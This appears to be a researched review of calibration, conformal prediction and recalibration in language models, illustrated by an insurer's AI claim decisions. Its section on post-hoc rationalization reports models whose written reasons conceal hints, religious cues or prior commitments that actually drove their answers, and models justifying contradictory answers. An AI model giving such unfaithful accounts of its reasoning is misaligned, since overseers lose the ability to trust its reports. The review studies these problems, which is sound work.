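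*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards high-confidence texts instead of cutting statements afterwards. The resulting texts stay close to the target and are more useful than filtered ones, especially when their statements depend on each other.

Output can have high coverage and still be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that the standard measure counts an empty text as factual. They recommend also reporting how many texts keep at least one statement, and whether what remains is enough to answer the question. An insurer that logs "factual at the 90% level" under a two-line letter should also log how much the filter removed.

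The guaranteed event also differs between methods. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), the event is that a set of sampled answers includes at least one correct answer, so most of the answers in the set could be wrong.

### Coverage within groups

Average coverage of 90% can combine good coverage for one group with poor coverage for another. Suppose the policy excludes the loss in 80% of the insurer's claims, and the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of those claims but for only 70% of the claims the insurer should pay. Overall coverage is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, but most of the errors fall on customers with valid claims.

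The simplest remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives the target coverage within every group, as long as the insurer defines the groups without looking at the calibration cases. The insurer can group claims by what is in the file, such as storm or theft, or by the right answer. If it groups them by the right answer, the software compares "covered" only with audited claims that the policy covered, and "not covered" only with those it did not. This would protect the customers in the example, because at least 90% of valid claims would have "covered" in their set.

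Separate thresholds need enough audited cases in each group. With a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine audited cases gets sets that contain every label. If 40 of the 500 audited claims are storm claims, the threshold for storms is the 37th smallest of their scores, and its coverage has a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points.

*Adaptive* methods are meant to adjust the threshold without naming groups. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict, from the wording of a request, how strict the threshold needs to be. They divided the scores by this prediction and then calibrated on separate cases. For three of the eight topics, the table shows what share of Gemma's filtered texts had no errors, with a target of 80%.

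| | One threshold | Adaptive | Separate threshold per topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Average distance from the target, all eight topics | 6.45 points | 0.85 points | 0.50 points |

For Mistral, the adaptive method reduced the average distance from 3.60 to 0.87 points. It removed about as many statements as the single threshold, but took more of them from the topics with more errors. Its results varied more across random splits.

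The adaptive method keeps the overall guarantee even if the network predicts badly, but the improvement within topics is not guaranteed. That improvement depends on the network having learned which requests are difficult, and an insurer would have to check this on its own groups of claims.

### Why no method can promise 90% for each claim

A reader of one record would want 90% coverage for claims exactly like the one in front of them. Statisticians call this *conditional coverage*. The theorem provides *marginal coverage*, which is an average. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee exact conditional coverage without assumptions about the data.

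In their proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare two worlds. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every individual file, however claims are distributed. In the second world, claims arrive as they do in ours, except that with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ the next file is exactly that of claim 4127 and the correct label is "covered".

If the exact file occurs only when inserted, its right label in the second world is always "covered", so the method must include that label at least 90% of the time. However, 500 audited claims from the second world contain the inserted file with probability at most $500\varepsilon$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the method almost always gets the same data in both worlds, so it must include "covered" at least 90% of the time in our world too. The same argument works for "not covered" and for any other file.

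Such a method does no better than one that ignores the file and lists every label 90% of the time and no labels the other 10%. For numerical answers, such as the size of a payout, the intervals have infinite expected length, according to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility from the theory of statistical tests, so recent work has not found a way around it.

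The theorem assumes that no exact case ever recurs, which is nearly true of insurance files because they contain names, dates and free text. When there are only a few possible kinds of case, setting a separate threshold for each kind solves the problem. With a large amount of data, an analyst can also get approximate conditional coverage by assuming that similar files have similar scores, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

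As a compromise, the insurer can require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all claims, including groups that nobody has defined. Setting the overall target to 99% achieves this. The sets would then miss the right answer for at most 1% of all claims, and even if all those claims fell in one such group, they would make up no more than a tenth of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for numerical answers, hardly any method can do better than this crude solution. The 99% target would give the insurer even more sets like the one for claim 4127.

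### When new claims differ from the audited ones

The guarantee also fails if the new claims stop resembling the calibration cases. A severe winter could bring unusual claims, the insurer could rewrite its policies, or the provider could update the model.

Chen and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind by calibrating on statements written by GPT-4, then filtering texts written by the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of correct texts could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and most clearly on mathematics problems. Some scores seemed to withstand the change, but they did so by removing many more true statements, and they behaved differently with other models.

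Another test replaced some true statements in the new texts with plausible false ones, and coverage dropped sharply. Adding false statements to a quarter of both the calibration and test data brought coverage back to the target, but left many more texts empty. When the calibration data contained too few false statements, coverage stayed well below the target. Recalibration therefore works only if the insurer knows roughly what has changed, and even then it can't make a weak score better at spotting errors.

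*Weighted* methods give more influence to the calibration cases that are most like the new one. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows how much coverage they can lose. In the form that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives, the insurer assigns each audited claim a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in advance, and

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_i, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

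Here $d_i$ measures how much the probabilities of the whole sequence of claims would change if audited claim $i$ and the new claim were swapped. It is 0 for exchangeable claims and at most 1.

If the insurer gives the latest 100 audited claims a weight of 1 and the older 400 a weight of 0, and each $d_i$ for the recent claims is 0.05, coverage is at least about 85%. However, the threshold is less precise because it is based on 100 claims instead of 500.

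But the insurer doesn't know the distances are 0.05. To measure them, it would have to compare recent claims with claims whose right answers it has not yet learned. Weighting by date assumes recent claims are the most similar to new ones, which is reasonable when customers' claims change gradually but not when a new policy wording took effect yesterday.

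## How does post-training change calibration, and how long does a measurement hold?

The insurer's audits describe one version of one model, and that version's calibration depends heavily on how it was trained. A model first learns to predict text (*pretraining*), which produces a *base model*. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons about problems. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, and post-training usually makes their calibration worse.

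### Two training goals

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining favours calibration. Suppose a model gives its main answers to some kind of question a 70% probability, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering the probability of those answers would improve its predictions, and pretraining is good at finding easy improvements like this.

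Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using agreement rates among answers grouped by meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned before answering. In their theory, a model can correct its probabilities only if it can predict which answer it will give, which is difficult when a long chain of reasoning comes first. They have proved only part of this theory, but the experiments match its predictions. The experiments also show that post-training can distort agreement rates, such as the 8 in 10 on claim 4127.

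Post-training often uses one of two kinds of reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), software checks each answer and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

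To see the difference from pretraining, suppose that "not covered" is the right answer for 75% of a certain kind of file, and that the model cannot tell these files apart. It gives "not covered" a probability of $p$. The pretraining penalty is lowest on average when $p$ matches the frequency, 0.75. The average right-or-wrong reward is

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. A reward for preferred answers has the same effect, because any probability left on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average.

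Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLVR therefore drives a model to put all its probability on a single written solution. Their proof shows only that this is one way to earn the maximum reward, since spreading the probability over several correct solutions earns just as much. But keeping some probability on the answer that is right 25% of the time never increases the expected reward.

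A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. A right answer scores 1 whether the model states 51% or 99%, and a wrong one scores 0 in both cases. "I don't know" also scores 0, so guessing never scores lower than admitting uncertainty.

### Evidence on RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's token probabilities against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. The base model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. The plots cover one model and part of one benchmark, and they don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

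Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in 2022. Setting the temperature of their one RLHF model to 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three different tests. Because one temperature worked for all three, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's preferences by a similar factor on each. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

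If RLHF distorts token probabilities, stated confidence might be a better choice. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this on five RLHF models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of them.

| | Agreement among ten answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
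| GPT-4, science questions | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, science questions | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, common misconceptions | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the team used the most probable one. This often helped, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives.

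Because many providers did not return token probabilities, the study estimated the models' probabilities from ten sampled answers. It therefore compared stated confidence with an agreement rate, though people often cite it as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities after RLHF.

Later studies that compared stated confidence with actual token probabilities disagree about which is better calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that flag harmful content and found that stated confidence was better calibrated for every model. Ma and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, where the ECE was 0.435 for stated confidence and 0.311 for token probabilities. An insurer should therefore audit both measures if it can log them.

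RLHF also affects stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. Models fine-tuned only on example answers gave a range of scores, while their RLHF versions mostly gave the highest ones.

To find the cause, the team tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, adding a random score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher score above the other, even when people had rejected the answer. When a good answer had a low score and a bad answer had a high one, the models ranked the bad answer first much more often than before.

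This bias would push stated confidence up whenever training prompts ask for a confidence score. But the ordinary RLHF models in the team's main experiment became more overconfident even though none of their training prompts asked for one. Perhaps the reward models also give higher scores to a confident tone, and the tone that the RLHF models learn carries over to the confidence scores they state, but the experiments did not test that.

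Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to give higher rewards for high confidence scores on good answers and low confidence scores on bad ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points on school mathematics and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

### A study that found little harm

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration at each stage of training. *Instruction tuning*, which trains a model on example requests and responses, made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse. Three later rounds of RLHF did not make it significantly worse.

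Several differences could explain why other studies found more harm:

- Zhu and colleagues compared the RLHF model with an instruction-tuned model that was already poorly calibrated. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its base model, so its plots include any harm from instruction tuning.
- They trained only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. In their own experiments, LoRA also limited the harm from instruction tuning.
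- Their preference data came from GPT-4's rankings of model responses, not from people.
- They measured token probabilities, whereas Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence.

Leng and colleagues also began with instruction-tuned models, so the starting point can't explain why their results disagree with this study's, though the other differences might. This study therefore shows that a light form of RLHF can leave token probabilities about as they were, but not that RLHF is harmless in general.

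Instruction tuning on 52,000 machine-written examples harmed calibration more than tuning on varied conversations written by volunteers, even with equal amounts of each. Two instruction-tuned models can therefore differ in calibration because of their training data.

### Rewarding only right answers

The measured effect of RLVR on calibration is more complicated than the worsening researchers often describe. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model's stated confidence on that task and six others.

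| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR lowered the ECE to 0.37 on the trained task. That is exactly the error rate, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model would get both scores by writing "100%" after every answer. The same is true on the other tasks. The ECE improved where RLVR raised accuracy, because more of the answers marked 100% were right, and got worse where accuracy hardly changed.

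Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. RLVR raised its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 49% to 60%, and the ECE of its token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. On one of the sets, however, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to 0.98. Overconfidence, measured only on groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. But the AUROC of stated confidence dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, which made it nearly useless for finding errors.

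Calibration can also look better because of which questions a model answers. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 on questions both models answered. But R1 declined to answer far less often, and its accuracy on the additional questions it answered was modest. An insurer comparing two versions should check whether the new one decides claims that the old one would have passed to a person.

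### Adding a reward for calibration

The last row of the table shows the method of Damani and colleagues, who subtract the Brier penalty from the right-or-wrong reward. For stated confidence $c$ and outcome $y$, the reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model maximizes its average reward by stating $c = p$. That average is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When $p = 0.75$, stating 75% earns 0.5625 on average, 90% earns 0.54 and 99% earns 0.505.

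Not every proper score works here. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, gets 0. A model could therefore do better by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Ma and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on one set of competition problems was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary RLVR, but the average over all five sets fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%.

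Their explanation is that the two goals conflict during training. When a model is already overconfident, a change that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence further. This is compatible with the algebra above, which describes the best possible result rather than the training process.

Ma and colleagues reward the two parts of the output separately. They reward the reasoning and answer according to whether the answer is right, and the tokens of the stated percentage according to how accurate the confidence is. The target for the percentage combines whether this answer was right with how often the model was right in eight attempts at the same problem. Average accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary RLVR, and the ECE was 0.128.

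A calibration reward can only teach a model about percentages that it actually tries. As Wang and colleagues show, the pressure to use a percentage more often is proportional to how often the model already uses it. If a model almost never writes "60%", it rarely gets the chance to learn when 60% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. (Ma and colleagues did get a better AUROC from the same reward and model, so the problem may depend on the details of training.)

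Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on equal numbers of examples for each target percentage. For a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the target is 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. The added stage improved calibration and discrimination for five kinds of reinforcement learning, while accuracy stayed similar.

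Calibration rewards can work for longer texts too. In *LoVeC* (2025), a confidence reward reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's calibration error on long answers by about five-sixths, and the answers became more accurate.

These experiments all used small open models. Independent tests of leading models show large differences in calibration between developers. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 ranked second at filling gaps in proofs, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2.

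### Recalibrating the figures on claim 4127

Customers cannot retrain a model that they rent, but they can correct its figures afterwards. The simplest method is *temperature scaling*, which chooses one temperature to fit past cases. With two possible answers, it divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$. For the token probability on claim 4127 and the temperature of 2.5 from 2022,

$$\ln\frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 3.48, \qquad \frac{3.48}{2.5} \approx 1.39, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.39}} \approx 0.80.$$

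The result matches the claim's agreement rate of 8 in 10 only by coincidence. It isn't calibrated, because a temperature of 2.5 suited a different model on different tasks. The insurer would have to find the temperature that best fits its own audited claims.

It would also need a separate temperature for each kind of figure. The audit found 75% accuracy when the stated confidence was 90%, and a temperature of 2 turns 90% into exactly 75%.

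When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of decisions ranked by confidence. It therefore cannot improve the AUROC, and the conformal set for claim 4127 would still contain both labels.

*Platt scaling* also allows a shift. It replaces a figure $c$ with

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\,+\,b)}},$$

where the analyst fits $a$ and $b$ to past outcomes. Temperature scaling is the special case $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The shift matters because temperature scaling can never take a figure from above 50% to below it.

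*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares temperature scaling and Platt scaling as corrections to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence in classifying texts, using 1,000 labelled examples for each. On one dataset, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.624 to 0.351, while Platt scaling lowered it from 0.624 to 0.005.

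That near-perfect result shows little about individual texts. After temperature scaling, the Brier score was 0.251, about the same as if every text had been given 50% confidence, so accuracy was probably around 15%. Giving every text 15% would score about 0.13, which is also roughly what Platt scaling scored. The corrected figures were therefore probably hardly better than a constant.

A single temperature may also be too crude a correction. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues found that one temperature lowered the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on exam questions only from 0.298 to 0.270, while predicting a different temperature for each token lowered it to 0.125. They fitted both corrections on general instructions, so a temperature fitted on exam questions might have done better. In *Restoring Calibration for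 Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a preference-trained model from 0.195 to 0.113, while further training for calibration lowered it to 0.024. Training on the ECE alone reduced accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing.

The insurer also can't assume that its figures are too high. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a decision model with an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767. A temperature of 2.5 would have widened that gap by lowering the model's confidence further. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) cut the same model's average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073 by fitting a separate temperature for each group of tasks.

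### When the model changes

A correction fitted to one model can fail on a new version, because both the probabilities the model gives and its accuracy can change. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-3.5 gave its answer to a medical licensing question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 55% of the time. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time at the same probability. A correction fitted to GPT-3.5 would have lowered GPT-4's nearly accurate 0.96 to 0.55.

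More recent studies of version changes mostly measure models' judgments instead of their confidence. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus rated the same research papers. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 to 21%. When the prompt told both versions to accept roughly the top 30%, the rates were still 92% and 12%. Across the prompts tested, changing the prompt moved one version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions was 43 to 79 points. If an insurer's refusal rate changed that much, its old audit would not describe its current decisions.

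Some disagreement between versions is random variation, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also compared repeat runs of each version. In three families of open models, switching to a new version changed which items ranked in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than repeating a run did. For one older Mistral model, even repeat runs agreed only weakly, so a comparison without them would have attributed too much of the disagreement to the update.

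Further training can also break a conformal guarantee. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote code. After more training, prediction sets built with the old threshold lost 25 percentage points of coverage. Recalculating the threshold with 200 stored cases reduced the loss to 2 points.

### When the cases change

Even if the model stays the same, a correction fitted to one subject may not suit another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested 448 transfers between subject areas for models that judge answers. Platt scaling fitted in one area worsened the Brier score in the other by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of the transfers. Fitting it in the new area improved the score by 0.118. The difference in accuracy between two areas poorly predicted whether recalibration would help, so an insurer cannot skip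 the new audit just because accuracy looks stable.

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In *Safety-Flag*, a Llama model had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful content but 0.730 on harmless content, which it often flagged by mistake. Its overall ECE would change whenever the share of harmful content did. If an insurer's system is well calibrated on claims it should refuse but poorly calibrated on claims it should pay, a storm that brings in many valid claims would suddenly make its confidence figures less reliable.

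### How long a measurement lasts

None of these studies establishes a fixed period for which a calibration measurement holds. If the insurer runs an open model on its own machines with unchanged settings, only the claims can change. With a rented model, the provider may also change something without telling the insurer. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment using the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. In May, GPT-4o's evaluations strongly affected the system under test. In June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers checked their procedure and concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. That is plausible, but a software fault could also produce eight results of exactly zero, and this is a single case.

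*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and rerunning it at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. The insurer can reuse its 500 randomly chosen claims without new audits, because its auditors' decisions about what the policy covers in each claim remain valid for a new model. The 400 earlier files are less suitable, because the insurer chose them based on the old model's 90% figures.

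Suppose the new version states 90% on 200 of the 500 claims and is right on 176 of them. Its accuracy on those 200 claims is 88%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 92%, so the stated figure needs little or no correction. If the insurer kept replacing 0.90 with 0.75, its records would understate how often these decisions are right by about 13 percentage points. The rerun can't show how the new version handles claims under policy wording introduced after the auditors reviewed the 500 files, so the insurer needs newly audited claims to measure that.

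## Is the confidence fitted to a decision already made?

An audit can show how often decisions marked 90% are right, but not how the model arrived at 90%. The record for claim 4127 also contains the model's written reasons, and a reader will probably assume that the reasons led to the refusal and that the 90% reflects their strength. The model may instead have settled on the refusal first. *Post-hoc rationalization* means producing reasons or confidence to fit a decision already reached. People who suspect it often run together three claims that need different evidence:

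- *The written reasons did not cause the decision.* This gains support if a detail that the reasons never mention changes the decision, or if the decision stays the same when the reasons change.
- *The model produced its confidence after the decision.* This gains support if the activity that determines the figure appears only once the model has written its answer.
- *The model became more confident because it had committed itself.* This gains support if the same answer to the same question gets a higher figure when the model has committed to it.

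The second claim is harmless by itself. A senior claims handler who checks a colleague's refusal also forms an opinion of it afterwards.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

The experiments closest to an insurer's work concern loans, hiring and university admissions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made pairs of files that differed in one detail, and looked for details that changed decisions but rarely appeared among the reasons. In tests on 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence about religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

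The effect is small, and other models often did cite the details that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. But an insurer could easily run the same test by changing something irrelevant in its audited files, such as the claimant's name, and comparing the decisions.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the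 model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on the judge and the hints. A second judging method gave 82.6% overall, and for the professor's opinion it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose types of hint Young reused, found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit and so easier to mention.

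Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers for words related to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

| | Hint appears in the reasoning | Hint appears in the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
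| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

A keyword search also counts passing mentions, so the figures are approximate. Still, an insurer that stores only the final answer and its short explanation could lose the only passage that shows what influenced the model.

Sarfati and colleagues tested how a model uses documents, which is closer to reading a claim file. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeat runs. The team measured change by comparing wording, so it may have missed short but important edits. The model disclosed what influenced it much more often when the team inserted a misleading article instead. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, and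 adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Models also justify contradictory answers without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested fifteen models on 4,834 pairs of opposite yes/no questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again. Its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The share of pairs with such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

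The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, and different facts could lead to different answers without any rationalization. But probes could partly detect the bias towards yes or no in the models' activations before the reasoning began, which counts against this explanation. An insurer could look for the same pattern by asking whether the policy covers a loss and, in a separate run, whether it excludes the loss.

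This line of work goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Young recounts, they found that models followed cues, such as an expert's suggested answer, without mentioning them. The experiments show that written reasons can be incomplete, but those reasons may still have affected the decision, because a cue could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer.

### Decisions that precede the reasoning

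Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for a model's decision in its activations before it wrote any reasons. The models they studied were deciding whether to use a software tool. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new one.

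*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for answers to questions. When the researchers steered a model towards a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes relied on false premises, sometimes reached a conclusion that did not follow from its premises, and often did both.

But some decisions form late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), for at least the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted a model's decision no better than the input text alone did, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68. By the end, the AUROC was 0.976. That final figure does not show that the decision existed earlier, since a probe at that point may only be detecting what the model has just written.

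In the swap experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, small models nearly always followed substituted reasoning, which also shows that written reasoning can control the answer. Both kinds of result can be true of the same model, because an early leaning could shape the reasoning, which could then determine the answer. The reasoning would then be a real cause of the decision and still be biased towards it.

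A model that reaches the same answer with and without reasoning is not necessarily rationalising. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answers matched mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. A model that immediately recognises a clear exclusion may still describe it accurately.

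Sarfati and colleagues measured how much reasoning changes the confidence figure. They gave a 32-billion-parameter forecaster an empty reasoning section so that it answered immediately, then compared these answers with its normal forecasts. The immediate answer matched its most common normal answer on 67% of the test questions. Its average confidence on each question was almost the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A reader can therefore learn little about the strength of this model's written argument from its confidence figure, though the figure could still be a fair estimate of how hard the question is.

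### Confidence that forms before anyone asks

In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B had already evaluated its answer by the line break that followed it. This is evidence against the idea that the model invents a percentage when the prompt asks for one.

The same team tested whether the confidence comes directly from the process that chooses the answer. They altered the activations at the last token before the answer, which produce the answer's first word, and the later confidence rating did not change. A probe at that token explained about 20% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 75% for a probe at the line break after the answer.

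In Gemma, then, the confidence does come after the answer, but the model forms it automatically, not because it was asked to. The confidence could still be biased in favour of the answer the model has just written.

### Confidence and the willingness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* adapts its design from experiments in which a rat chooses between two options and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. The model first answers a question and, in a separate step, rates its confidence, but has not yet been told that it will have another choice. Later it is shown its answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

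The study then compares how well the earlier rating predicts two things, the decision to commit or abstain and the correctness of the answer:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The study covers eight models, four of them reasoning models, and 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. The average gap was 0.16. For token probabilities in the non-reasoning models, where the study could measure them most reliably, the average gap was only 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

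A gap between how well confidence predicts decisions and how well it predicts correctness proves little by itself. If a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds 60%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. The study therefore removed the part of each non-reasoning model's confidence ratings that token probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The study concludes that part of stated confidence is tied to commitment rather than correctness.

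Shared errors could produce the same result. If a model overestimates how good an answer is, that error can raise the rating and later lead the model to commit. The study treats errors in the rating as noise that would predict neither outcome, but this is true only if the same errors don't affect the decision. Under either explanation, part of the stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

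The activations of Gemma 4 31B show the same imbalance. Just after the model answered, before it had seen the option to abstain, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the model's readiness to commit appeared after it had answered. Steering the model towards low confidence made it abstain more often, even when the researchers used only the part of the confidence direction not shared with token probabilities.

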